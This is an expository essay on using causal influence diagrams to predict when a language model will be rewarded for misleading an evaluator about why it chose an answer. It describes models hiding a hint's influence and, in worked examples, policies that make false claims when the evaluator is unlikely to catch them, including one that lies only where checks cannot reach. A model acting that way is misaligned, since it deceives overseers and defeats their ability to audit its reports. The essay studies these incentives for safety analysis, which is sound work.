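# Using influence diagrams to predict when a rewarded self-explanation will mislead

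## A model that explains itself to the evaluator who rewards it

Developers of language models often ask a model why it gave a particular answer. They read the reply to find errors and to judge whether the stated reasons are the real ones. In training they may also score the reply, which shifts the model's later behaviour towards replies that score well. The evaluator who assigns the score seldom sees everything that happened inside the model. A causal influence diagram represents this arrangement as a graph showing what the model can observe when it chooses its words, what those words affect, and what determines the reward. An analyst can use the graph to ask, before the model has produced anything, whether the arrangement rewards misleading the evaluator.

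Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question, and the prompt includes a hint that an expert favours option B. The model answers B because of the hint and would otherwise have chosen a different option. When asked why it chose B, it says it worked the answer out on the merits. The evaluator has some inconclusive evidence of how the model reached its answer, and rewards reasoning on the merits more than following a hint.

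This setup is close to a real experiment, except for the reward. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) prefaced questions with a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option, let the model answer, and then asked why it had chosen that option. In three small open-weight models, the sentence raised the rate of picking the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points compared with the same questions without it. Yet in their explanations, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The experiment did not reward the models for their explanations, so the omissions alone are not evidence of what a reward would do.

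At least one real evaluator has the same preference as the one in the example. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths problems together with a block of worked solutions, and instructed it not to use the solutions. They then had a reward model, a program that scores text in place of a human judge, rate the responses. Correct responses that disclosed using the solutions scored lower on average than correct responses that did not. The reward model saw only the prompt and the response, so it could not check whether a response without a disclosure had been produced without the solutions.

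When a model explains itself to the evaluator who rewards it, two separate questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the arrangement rewards misleading the evaluator, which can be asked before anyone has seen an output. The second arises after the model has given a misleading explanation, and is how far knowledge of the reward supports the claim that the model was deceiving.

### Nodes, edges and policies

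Influence diagrams were first used to help people make hard decisions. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) traces their first use to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and tried to measure the value of the information that the Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. In *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their original paper, Howard and Matheson (2005) presented the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without mathematical training can read.

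Earlier users of influence diagrams wanted advice on what to do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the diagrams to predict how a machine-learning system will behave after training on a given objective. If training pushes a system towards higher reward, then good advice for a reward-maximiser also predicts what the trained system will do. This step is the method's weakest point, because training does not always find the best available behaviour.

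An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node represents something the world determines, such as the weather. A decision node represents a choice the system makes, and a utility node represents a quantity it aims to maximise. Arrows, or edges, show direct causal influence, and following them never leads back to the starting node. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it shows that the system can observe the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses.

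A policy is a rule, possibly random, that takes the system from what it observes to what it does. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility. To compute one, an analyst needs the graph, the functions that determine each variable except the decision from its parents, and the probabilities of whatever the graph leaves out. Together these form a structural causal influence model. Many such models share one graph, so Everitt and colleagues say that a graph *admits* an incentive when at least one model with that graph has it. They give graphical tests for four incentives, which concern what a system would gain by knowing or controlling something and what its decisions respond to.

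### The diagram of the explanation problem

No published study appears to have applied the full set of these tests to a model's explanation of its own answer. The diagram that follows is thus an application of Everitt and colleagues' definitions and not one of their results. It starts after the model has answered, so the answer itself is fixed and needs no node. Five variables remain:

- **C**, the real cause, is a chance node: what in fact led the model to its answer, here either the hint or the merits.
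- **E**, the explanation, is the decision: the model credits the hint or claims the merits.
- **O**, the evaluator's evidence, is a chance node: whatever the evaluator learns about the real cause other than from the explanation. The evaluator might, for instance, run the question again without the hint and see whether the answer changes.
- **V**, the verdict, is a chance node: what the evaluator concludes about the explanation.
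- **U**, the reward, is the utility node.

The edges are C→E, C→O, E→V, O→V and V→U. The model has access to the real cause when it explains itself, and the cause also leaves traces that the evaluator may find. The evaluator weighs the explanation against those traces and reaches a verdict, which determines the reward.

Many of the diagram's assumptions are expressed by missing arrows. There is no arrow from C to U, so the truth about the answer affects the reward only through the verdict. There is also none from E to O, so the model cannot alter the evidence through its choice of words. V is a chance node, even though a person may give the verdict, because the diagram treats the evaluator's way of judging as fixed. An evaluator who adapts to the model's policy would need their own decision node, and the problem would become a game.

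The C→E arrow is the most open to dispute. Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation comes from a separate computation, a further pass over text that already contains the answer, and nothing guarantees that this pass has access to whatever caused the answer. C is the fact that the hint *caused* the answer, and a model could read the hint in the prompt without having access to that fact. An analyst who thinks the model lacks this access should use a diagram without the arrow.

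### How information travels through a graph

To work out what a diagram implies, an analyst has to know which variables carry information about which others, and how that changes when someone observes part of the graph. The rule for this is d-separation. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it with the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn, and the same example can illustrate all the patterns that matter.

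Rain wets the lawn, and the wet lawn wets Mr Jones's shoes, so the three form a chain. If Mr Jones learns that it rained, he has reason to expect wet shoes. But if he already knows that the lawn is wet, learning about the rain gives him no further reason to expect them.

The weather also determines the morning forecast and how green the grass will be. This is a fork, with the weather as the common cause. The forecast doesn't affect the grass, but it is informative about it because both depend on the weather. If Mr Jones knew the weather, he could ignore the forecast.

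Now suppose a timer runs the sprinkler regardless of the weather. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the lawn, so the lawn is a collider, a point where two arrows meet. Here observation has the opposite effect. While Mr Jones knows nothing about the lawn, the sprinkler is no guide to the rain. Once he sees that the lawn is wet and finds that the sprinkler was off, he can be fairly sure it rained. His wet shoes would have been nearly as good evidence as the wet lawn, since the lawn made them wet.

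Observing the middle variable of a chain or a fork closes the path through it. A collider closes its path unless the collider or something downstream of it is observed. A set of observed variables d-separates two others if it leaves every path between them closed, in which case neither can carry any further information about the other.

In the explanation problem, two directed paths lead from the real cause to the reward, C→E→V→U and C→O→V→U. Holding the explanation fixed closes the path through E but leaves the path through O open, so the real cause can still affect the reward. A claim that the answer was chosen on its merits may get less reward when the hint produced the answer, because the evidence may reveal this. Without O, the explanation d-separates the real cause from the reward, so the claim gets the same expected reward whether it is true or false. The reward model in Ferreira and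 colleagues' experiment was in roughly that position.

The verdict V is a collider between the explanation E and the evaluator's evidence O. Someone who already knows the real cause learns nothing about the evidence from the explanation alone. If they also learn that the model claimed to have answered on the merits and received an unfavourable verdict, they can infer that the evidence probably pointed to the hint. Learning the size of the reward U instead of the verdict would also support this inference, because U is downstream of V.

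### Incentive, intention and deception

An *incentive* is a property of the arrangement, so two models in the same arrangement face the same incentive, though one of them may never learn to act on it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe incentives as some of the forces that shape behaviour, and say that an analyst can study them without fully understanding a system's internals. The other forces they list include limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

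*Intention* concerns why a system chose as it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that requires no access to inner states. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have burned it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. In the hint case, suppose honestly crediting the hint were guaranteed to bring the same favourable verdict. If that would be just as good for the model, then it gave its original explanation in order to get the verdict.

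According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, many philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. On Thomas Carson's version, someone deceives by intentionally causing another person to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The deceiver need not believe it is false. If Michael has no idea what state a bridge is in, convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. Similarly, a model with no access to the real cause of its answer might still deceive if it said the answer's merits were the cause in order to win a favorable verdict, and had no view of whether that was true.

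*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines belief by behaviour, so the term can apply to a model. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. The paper's formal definition of deception requires the agent to intend to cause the target's *decision*, whereas Carson's requires the deceiver to intend the target's false belief. The two definitions differ little in the hint case, because the evaluator's verdict is both its conclusion and the decision that determines the model's reward.

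Some researchers also use a definition of deception that leaves out intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its causal effects, as a signal that systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This definition is easier to test, but it covers both a deliberate plan and an unthinking habit when they have that effect, so it is poorly suited to finding out which of them produced a given explanation. The survey presents it as a complement to intention-based definitions, which it still considers essential where adversarial goals are explicit or a system's reasoning traces suggest strategic manipulation.

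### Three kinds of false explanation

The model that cites the merits as its reason may have come to do so in different ways. In *concealment*, it has access to the real cause but withholds it because of what the evaluator would conclude. In *confabulation*, it lacks access to the real cause, or does not use it, and produces a plausible account instead. In a *reward-shaped habit*, training has reinforced flattering explanations, and the model now gives one without calculating how the evaluator will respond. A habit can coexist with confabulation, since training may reward plausible stories from a model that does not know the real cause.

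People also confabulate. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, discusses a study in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, then explained their choice by features such as softness or colour. Bortolotti considers them sincere, because people who report what they know to be untrue are lying rather than confabulating. She also allows that some participants may have heard "why did you choose this?" as a request for good reasons rather than causes. A model asked why it chose B could likewise respond with reasons in favour of B. But the model in the example also makes a claim about how it chose when it says "I worked it out on the merits".

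Ferreira and colleagues show that selection by a reward model can reduce admissions without retraining the model or changing how it reasons. They drew 16 responses per maths problem and let the reward model pick the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses admitting to the forbidden solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The fall is small because the model rarely admitted to them in the first place. Training that reinforces the selected responses could make the model habitually leave out such admissions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also report evidence suggesting that reward models make responses less faithful about the cues that influenced them.

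Even reading the model's reasoning may not settle which kind one has found. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before answering, had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of them, the thinking text contained words connected with the hint and the visible answer contained none. The reverse occurred in 0.5 percent. Some of this may be concealment, but Young counted keywords, so a passing mention of an "expert" counts as acknowledgment whether or not the model had recognised the expert's influence. Young hypothesises that the pattern is an artifact of training, because a model rewarded only for its final answers may learn to leave the hint out of them without intending to deceive anyone.

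## Four incentives that can be read from an influence diagram

Whether a setup rewards a model for misleading its evaluator depends on what the model would gain by knowing some things and changing others. Everitt and colleagues illustrate their four incentives with two problems, neither of which involves a model explaining itself.

In *grade prediction*, a university uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. In the diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The model observes gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. The university does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of race or gender.

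In *content recommendation*, a system chooses posts for a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but don't want the system to polarise people to make their clicks easier to predict.

### The model behind the graph

In a structural causal influence model, each node has its own background variable, which stands for whatever the diagram leaves out. These variables are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness. Each node's function takes its parents and its background variable as inputs, so the values of the background variables and the system's policy together determine the value of every node.

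The decision has no function until someone supplies a policy to serve as one. The analyst then has an ordinary structural causal model and can work out what would happen under an intervention. To set a variable X to the value x, the analyst replaces X's function with the constant x and recalculates everything downstream. W_x is the value that another variable W would then have. The background variables keep their values, so W and W_x describe the same applicant or user under two different conditions. A *soft* intervention replaces X's function with another function of the same parents, rather than with a constant.

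In what follows, D is the decision, U the total utility, π a policy and 𝔼 an expected value.

### Value of information

An observation is *material* if the system's best attainable expected utility falls when it loses that observation. Value of information extends the idea to variables the system cannot currently see. The analyst adds an information link from X to the decision and checks whether X is material in the enlarged model. X has value of information if

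max_π 𝔼[U] with the link X→D > max_π 𝔼[U] without it.

The definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision, since a link from an effect of the decision back to the decision would create a cycle. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a simple example in which X is a coin toss and the utility is 1 if the decision matches it and 0 otherwise. A system that sees the coin always gets 1, while one that doesn't gets 0.5 on average.

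In the graphical test, X is *nonrequisite* if the decision and all the *other* observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. Otherwise, X is *requisite*. A graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite when the graph includes the link X→D.

In grade prediction, high school is requisite because it gives information about the applicant's education and therefore about their grade. Gender is nonrequisite. The model does not observe race, and observing it would not improve the prediction, because in the diagram race affects the grade only through high school, which the model already observes.

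Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a way to run the test by hand. In their example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It has a step count from a fitness tracker, and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. To test the distance estimate, we mark the decision and the step count as known. We first check that arrows lead forward from the decision to the utility. Then we start at the utility and look for a route to the distance estimate, going backwards along arrows and switching to forwards at any point, but never passing through a marked node. If we reach a marked node while going forwards, we turn round and go backwards again. From fitness, the route leads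 back to physical activity and forward to the step count, where it has to turn round. It never reaches the distance estimate, which is therefore nonrequisite. Physical activity is one step from fitness, so the system would benefit from observing it if it could.

Everitt and colleagues prove the test both sound and complete. *Soundness* means that a variable that fails the test has no value of information in any model with that graph. If the known variables d-separate X from the utility, seeing X cannot change what the system should expect from any choice. *Completeness* means that a variable that passes has value of information in at least one model with that graph, so no test that uses only the graph can be sharper. A variable that passes may still have no value of information in the particular system an analyst is worried about, because that also depends on the system's functions. The other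 three tests can likewise rule out an incentive from the graph alone, but they cannot confirm that a particular system has one.

Completeness was the harder half to prove. If X and the utility are not d-separated, they are statistically dependent in some model, but dependence alone doesn't make X worth knowing. For example, if X adds a bonus to the utility whatever the system does, knowing X helps predict the utility but doesn't help the system choose. Everitt and colleagues say that a proof attempted by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 missed this gap, and they close it by constructing a model in which every optimal policy has to use X.

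The remaining tests use the *minimal reduction* of a graph, which is the graph with the information links from all nonrequisite observations deleted. In grade prediction, this deletes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade and keeps the one from high school. At least one optimal policy is always still available after the deletion. Any optimal policy can be turned into such a policy by treating each nonrequisite observation as though it always had the same value. The modified policy does just as well because the nonrequisite observations give no information about the utility beyond what the requisite ones give.

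### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to X if, for some setting of the background variables, fixing X at some value x would change the decision from D to a different value D_x. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

The diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though the model never observes race, because the path from race to high school to predicted grade survives in the minimal reduction. There can be no response incentive on gender, because the reduction deleted the arrow that was gender's only path to the prediction.

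Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that *all* optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. For grade prediction, they suggest removing the applicant's high school from the model's inputs, which cuts the only path from race to the prediction.

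After that change, the diagram no longer admits a response incentive on race, but it now admits value of information for race. The model no longer receives the school as an input, so the applicant's race could help it predict the grade. The redesigned model would use race if that information were available, for example through an input that unexpectedly correlates with race.

The result about gender guarantees only that *some* optimal policy ignores gender. If two predictions are equally good for an applicant, another optimal policy could use gender to choose between them. A trained model that falls short of the optimum might also respond to gender. The test can therefore show that accuracy doesn't require a response to gender, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model won't respond to it.

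A response incentive is sometimes desirable. For example, a designer who installs a shutdown button would want the system to have a reason to respond to it.

Soundness holds because, if X has no path to the decision in the minimal reduction, the optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations cannot respond to X. The completeness proof constructs an example. Let S be a hidden quantity that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X normally be 1. The system observes W = X·S, chooses D as +1 or −1, and receives U = S·D. Its best policy is to copy W, which earns 1 every time. If X is set to 0, W is also 0 and carries no information about S, so the system's decisions match S only by chance and earn 0 on average. If an optimal policy had made the same decisions as when X was 1, it would still have earned 1, so every optimal policy must respond to X.

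In more complicated graphs, information may reach the system through colliders that it observes. The proof then uses a row of hidden signs, and each collider shows only whether two neighbouring signs agree. The system can multiply its observations together to recover the sign it needs. The same construction supplies the missing half of the proof for value of information. The model is very artificial, but completeness requires only that one model compatible with the graph has the incentive. When a graph "admits a response incentive", the model that proves it may therefore look nothing like the system being analysed.

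### Value of control

X has positive value of control if the system could do better by choosing X's function as well as its own policy:

max_π 𝔼[U] < max_{π,g} 𝔼[U_g],

where g is a soft intervention on X, so the new function has to work with the same parents as the old one. A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

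The gender node in the grade-prediction example shows why the test uses the minimal reduction. The full graph has a directed path from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy, but that path includes an observation that an optimal policy can ignore. Controlling gender therefore could not improve the best attainable accuracy.

Soundness again follows from the optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. X cannot reach the utility in the reduced graph, so the system gains nothing by choosing X's function. The completeness proof has two cases. If the path from X to the utility bypasses the decision, X is set to 0 and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. Switching X to 1 then raises the utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, the proof uses the puzzle with the hidden sign, but X is normally 0, which makes the system's observation useless. Switching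 X to 1 makes the observation informative and raises the expected utility from 0 to 1. Control can therefore be valuable because it changes an outcome or because it gives the system better information.

Value of control is much too broad to be a good guide to behaviour. In content recommendation, every node except the decision admits it, including the opinions the user held before the system acted. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once but has no way to do so. Such an incentive cannot explain any of the program's moves.

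### Instrumental control incentives

The last of the four incentives applies only to variables that the system can influence. Its definition uses the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}, which is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the system's actual decision stayed the same. An analyst can calculate this utility in three steps.

1. Hold the background variables fixed, set the decision to d, and note the value that X takes. This is X_d.
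2. Go back to the decision that the optimal policy makes.
3. Set X to X_d, leave everything that does not depend on X alone, and calculate the utility.

The effect of d thus reaches the utility only by way of X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the system has observed, if for every optimal policy

𝔼[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ 𝔼[U | observations].

The 2021 definition does not specify which decision d refers to. In 2020, Carey and colleagues had explicitly required that the two sides differ for *some* alternative decision d, and the later proof uses d in the same way.

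Suppose political posts get 6 clicks from the user with their current opinions, and 3 more because they make the user more partisan. Apolitical posts get 5 clicks and don't change the user's opinions. The optimal choice is political posts, with 9 clicks. Let d be the apolitical posts. Then U_{X_d} is 6, the number of clicks the political posts would get if the user's opinions were those the apolitical posts would have produced. Since this differs from the 9 clicks above, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

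The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is the easiest of the four. A graph admits this incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it and so never uses an information link. If the decision can't reach X, then X_d is just X. If X can't reach the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, which proves soundness. For completeness, let the decision be 0 or 1, and let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if X took the value it has under decision 0, the utility would be 0.

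A system can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its effect on that variable doesn't determine its choice. In the example with invented numbers, political posts would still win by 6 clicks to 5 if they had no effect on opinions. The definition also requires only that the effect change the system's utility, whether by raising or lowering it. If political posts got 8 clicks and then lost one by irritating the user, the system would still show them, and it would have an instrumental control incentive on the irritation even though the irritation lowers its utility. Everitt and colleagues describe an earlier account of intention, by Kleiman-Weiner and others, as more refined in this respect because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, but they add that this earlier account lacks a proper formal definition. If a system has no instrumental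 control incentive on X, any influence it has on X is at most a side effect, as when its best policy happens to alter something that never feeds back into its utility.

In content recommendation, both the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on a path from posts to utility. The system may therefore do better by changing opinions, perhaps because more emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the path to utility through opinions is gone. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which the designers want because it gives the system a reason to offer posts the user would like.

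Whether the redesign works in practice depends on the prediction model. If its training data come from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to exclude. One remedy is to train it on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Carey and colleagues also warn more generally that removing the incentive on one variable may leave decisions unchanged if there is still an incentive on a proxy for it.

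None of the four tests measures how strong an incentive is. In the invented example, the graph would be the same whether partisanship was worth 3 clicks or 3,000. To know whether an incentive outweighs a competing pressure, an analyst has to estimate the functions, which removes much of the appeal of a purely graphical method.

### Names in the earlier papers

The theory was published in stages, and its terms changed between papers. In a 2019 preprint, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues covered only value of information and value of control, which they called "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives". They called the minimal reduction the "reduced graph". Carey and colleagues added response incentives and control incentives in 2020, and the 2021 paper renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives".

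| Incentive on X | What to look for in the graph | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | X is requisite after adding X→D | Observation incentive |
| Response incentive | Path from X to D in the minimal reduction | Response incentive |
| Value of control | Path from X to U in the minimal reduction | Intervention incentive |
| Instrumental control incentive | Path from D through X to U | Control incentive |

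### Why the arrows have to be causal

Two diagrams can match on every probability but imply different incentives. Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of diagrams in an appendix.

Two influence diagrams can give the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives. For example, if a variable X copies the decision D and the utility U copies X, the true graph is D→X→U. Someone who only records what happens under different policies could instead draw arrows from D to X and from D to U, and would still get all the probabilities right. In the true graph, there is an instrumental control incentive on X because the system affects its utility through X. The other graph has no such incentive because it has no arrow from X to U.

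The other pair differs in the direction of an arrow. Suppose Mr Jones bases his decision about the lawn on the morning forecast. The weather causes the forecast, but a diagram with that arrow reversed could fit the same probabilities. In the correct diagram, the weather can have a response incentive, because a change in the weather would change the forecast and so perhaps his decision. It can't have one in the reversed diagram, where no path leads from the weather to his decision. Older work on influence diagrams accepted both versions, because it required arrows to be causal only downstream of the decision.

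Value of information is the exception because it depends on how much information one variable provides about another, so a diagram with the right probabilities is enough. Everitt, Fox and colleagues mention a complementary result that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

An analyst therefore has to know the causal structure before trusting any of the other tests. This is easier for machine-learning systems because many of the arrows follow from design choices, such as what the system observes and what its reward depends on. When there is doubt about an arrow between two variables that aren't decisions, it is safer to draw it. A model in which the arrow has no effect still fits the larger graph, so an unnecessary arrow can at worst cause a false alarm, whereas leaving out a real one can make a dangerous arrangement look safe. Information links need more care, because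 crediting the system with an observation it doesn't have could make some other variable look redundant when it is worth knowing. Diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

### More than one decision

All the results so far concern a single decision. That is enough to model a single explanation, a classifier, the choice of a whole policy in a reinforcement-learning problem, or any system that makes one choice and is rewarded for it immediately. A model that answers a series of follow-up questions makes several decisions, and the theory for several decisions is less complete.

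Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the value-of-information test to *soluble* diagrams with several decisions. Roughly, a diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one can be found without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed. A system that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition, and so do some systems that don't remember everything.

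With several decisions, one round of deletions may not be enough, because removing a nonrequisite link into one decision can make a link into another nonrequisite. The analyst therefore repeats the process until no nonrequisite links remain. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph. A chance node X has value of information for a decision in at least one model if and only if the link from X to that decision survives. Nilsson and Lauritzen had proved in 2000 that deleting the nonrequisite links is safe, and the new result is that each surviving link can be valuable to the decision.

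The old completeness proof fails here because one decision can make another's information unnecessary. Suppose the utility depends on whether the system's final action matches X, and both an early and a late decision can observe X. The early decision doesn't need to observe X, because the late one can match it. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a separate task for the late decision. The early decision determines which position in a hidden string of digits the late decision can observe, and the late decision must output a position and the digit there. The utility depends on whether that digit is correct and whether the position shows that the early decision matched X. The system can then achieve maximum utility only if the early decision observes X. For longer sequences, the proof nests such tasks and solves them from the last decision backwards.

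They apply the test to a setting in which a person suggests an action at each step and an AI system then chooses what to do. The suggestions can have value of information for the system, which formally supports an earlier claim that a system can learn what is rewarded from the orders it receives.

The extension does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Suppose an early decision affects both a later decision and the utility. The early decision passes the graphical test, but remembering it has no value, because the system can choose one best early decision in advance and always make it. For diagrams that are not soluble, Lee and Bareinboim showed in 2020 that an optimal policy can ignore certain variables, but their result is not a complete test. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives with several decisions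 to future work, along with diagrams with more than one agent.

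## A worked example of a rewarded explanation

An analyst who adds numbers to the diagram of the explanation problem can compare what each graphical test detects with what a reward-maximising model would do. The results below are derived from the theorems of Everitt and colleagues and are not published findings. The numbers are invented.

Suppose the hint causes the model's answer with probability 0.2, and the merits cause it otherwise. The reward is 1 for a verdict of "merits", 0.3 for "hint", and −1 for "caught in a false statement". With probability *a*, the evaluator learns the real cause and catches any explanation that contradicts it. Otherwise, the evaluator believes whatever the model says.

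### An evaluator with no evidence

Without the evaluator's evidence O, the explanation E d-separates the real cause C from the reward, so C is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction deletes the link C→E. The reduced graph then has no directed path from C to the explanation or the reward. C therefore has no value of information, response incentive or value of control, whatever the model's parameters are.

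With the numbers above, a model that always cites the merits as its reason earns a reward of 1. An honest model earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 on average. The policy with the highest reward therefore gives the same explanation whatever happened inside the model, and that explanation is false one time in five.

Because there is no response incentive, the reward gives the model no reason to be honest, but the model won't necessarily say something false. If the reward for a verdict of "hint" were also 1, honesty would be optimal, but so would every other policy. Suppose instead that the evaluator favored admissions, with a reward of 1 for "hint" and 0.3 for "merits". Since the evaluator can't check whether an admission is true, the best policy would be to credit the hint every time, and the explanation would be false four times in five.

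### Evidence the model cannot see

Adding O back opens a second path, C→O→V→U, which fixing E does not block. C is now requisite, so the link C→E remains in the minimal reduction, and the graph admits all three of the incentives it ruled out without O.

If the merits caused the answer, claiming them is true and earns 1, the most the model can get. The interesting case is an answer that the hint caused:

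- Falsely claiming the merits earns (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × (−1) = 1 − 2*a*.
- Crediting the hint earns 0.3.

The two are equal at *a* = 0.35. At *a* = 0.2 the false claim earns 0.6, twice as much as honesty. At *a* = 0.5 it earns nothing on average, so honesty is the better choice. The graph is the same for every value of *a*, because *a* is a parameter of the function that determines O.

The response incentive appears only above the threshold of 0.35, where every optimal policy responds to C by crediting the hint when the hint was the cause and claiming the merits otherwise. Below the threshold, the model does best to ignore C and always claim the merits, as it would if the evaluator had no evidence. At exactly 0.35 both policies are optimal, and since one of them ignores C, there is still no response incentive.

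The value of information for C depends on the same threshold. A model that couldn't observe C would always claim the merits and earn 1 − 0.4*a*. Above the threshold, observing C lets it earn 0.86 by being honest, an improvement of 0.4*a* − 0.14. Below it, observing C has no value because the model would give the same explanation either way.

An evaluator can also move the threshold. In general it is

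(reward for "merits" − reward for "hint") / (reward for "merits" − reward for "caught"),

which here is 0.7 / 2. How often the hint causes the answer makes no difference. Raising the reward for "hint" to 0.8 would lower the threshold to 0.1, and so would lowering the reward for "caught" to −6.

A real model may not switch at the calculated point, or at all. Some evidence suggests that current models can follow such a boundary, but it comes from a game about costly effort rather than lying. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could pay for information that mostly benefited others. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra tracked a calculated private-incentive boundary with mean absolute errors between 0.013 and 0.030.

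### Influence over the verdict

The verdict V lies on the path E→V→U with or without the evaluator's evidence, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on V. With the numbers in this example, the incentive is present on both sides of the threshold.

When the hint caused the answer, the best explanation depends on *a*. At *a* = 0.2, it is the false claim, which earns 0.6. The model would earn 0.3 if the verdict were the one an honest explanation would have produced. At *a* = 0.5, the best explanation is the honest one, which earns 0.3. The model would earn 0 on average if the verdict were the one a false claim would have produced. In both cases the two sides of the definition differ, so the incentive exists.

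The model has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict even when the merits caused its answer. In that case, the true claim earns 1, while the verdict that would have followed from crediting the hint earns 0.3 − 1.3*a*, so the best way to act on the incentive is to tell the truth.

Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that travels through one chosen variable. In the explanation problem, the explanation affects reward only through the verdict, V, so there is an instrumental control incentive on V exactly when the choice of explanation makes a difference to expected reward. It usually will if the evaluator takes explanations into account when scoring.

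Everitt and colleagues also mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced system would try to manipulate its human overseer to get reward, and suggest reading it as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. The worked example is a reason to be cautious about that reading, because honest and misleading explanations can both get reward by influencing the overseer's behaviour. Finding the incentive therefore doesn't predict which kind of explanation the model will give.

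A more detailed graph doesn't solve this. Suppose the analyst adds a node W for whether the verdict is wrong about the real cause, with arrows from C and V. The reward depends on what the verdict is, not on whether it is right, so no arrow leads from W to U, and there can be no instrumental control incentive on W. Yet under the best policy at *a* = 0.2, the evaluator reaches a wrong verdict in 16 percent of all cases. The model is rewarded for the favourable verdict, and the error is a side effect. An analyst who looked only for an incentive to make the evaluator wrong would find none and might wrongly conclude that the arrangement was safe.

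### Evidence the model can see

So far the model has had to explain itself without knowing what evidence the evaluator found. Suppose it now observes that evidence, O, before explaining itself, which adds the link O→E. O passes the test for value of information because the path O→V→U stays open when E and C are fixed.

At *a* = 0.5, a model that can't see the evidence does best by being honest and earns 0.86. A model that can see it does best by crediting the hint when the evaluator already knows about it, and claiming the merits the rest of the time. Its expected reward is

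0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.93.

The extra 0.07 comes entirely from false claims that the evaluator cannot catch. One explanation in ten is now false, but every explanation the evaluator can check is true. An evaluator who judged the model by those checks would therefore conclude that the model never misreports its reasons.

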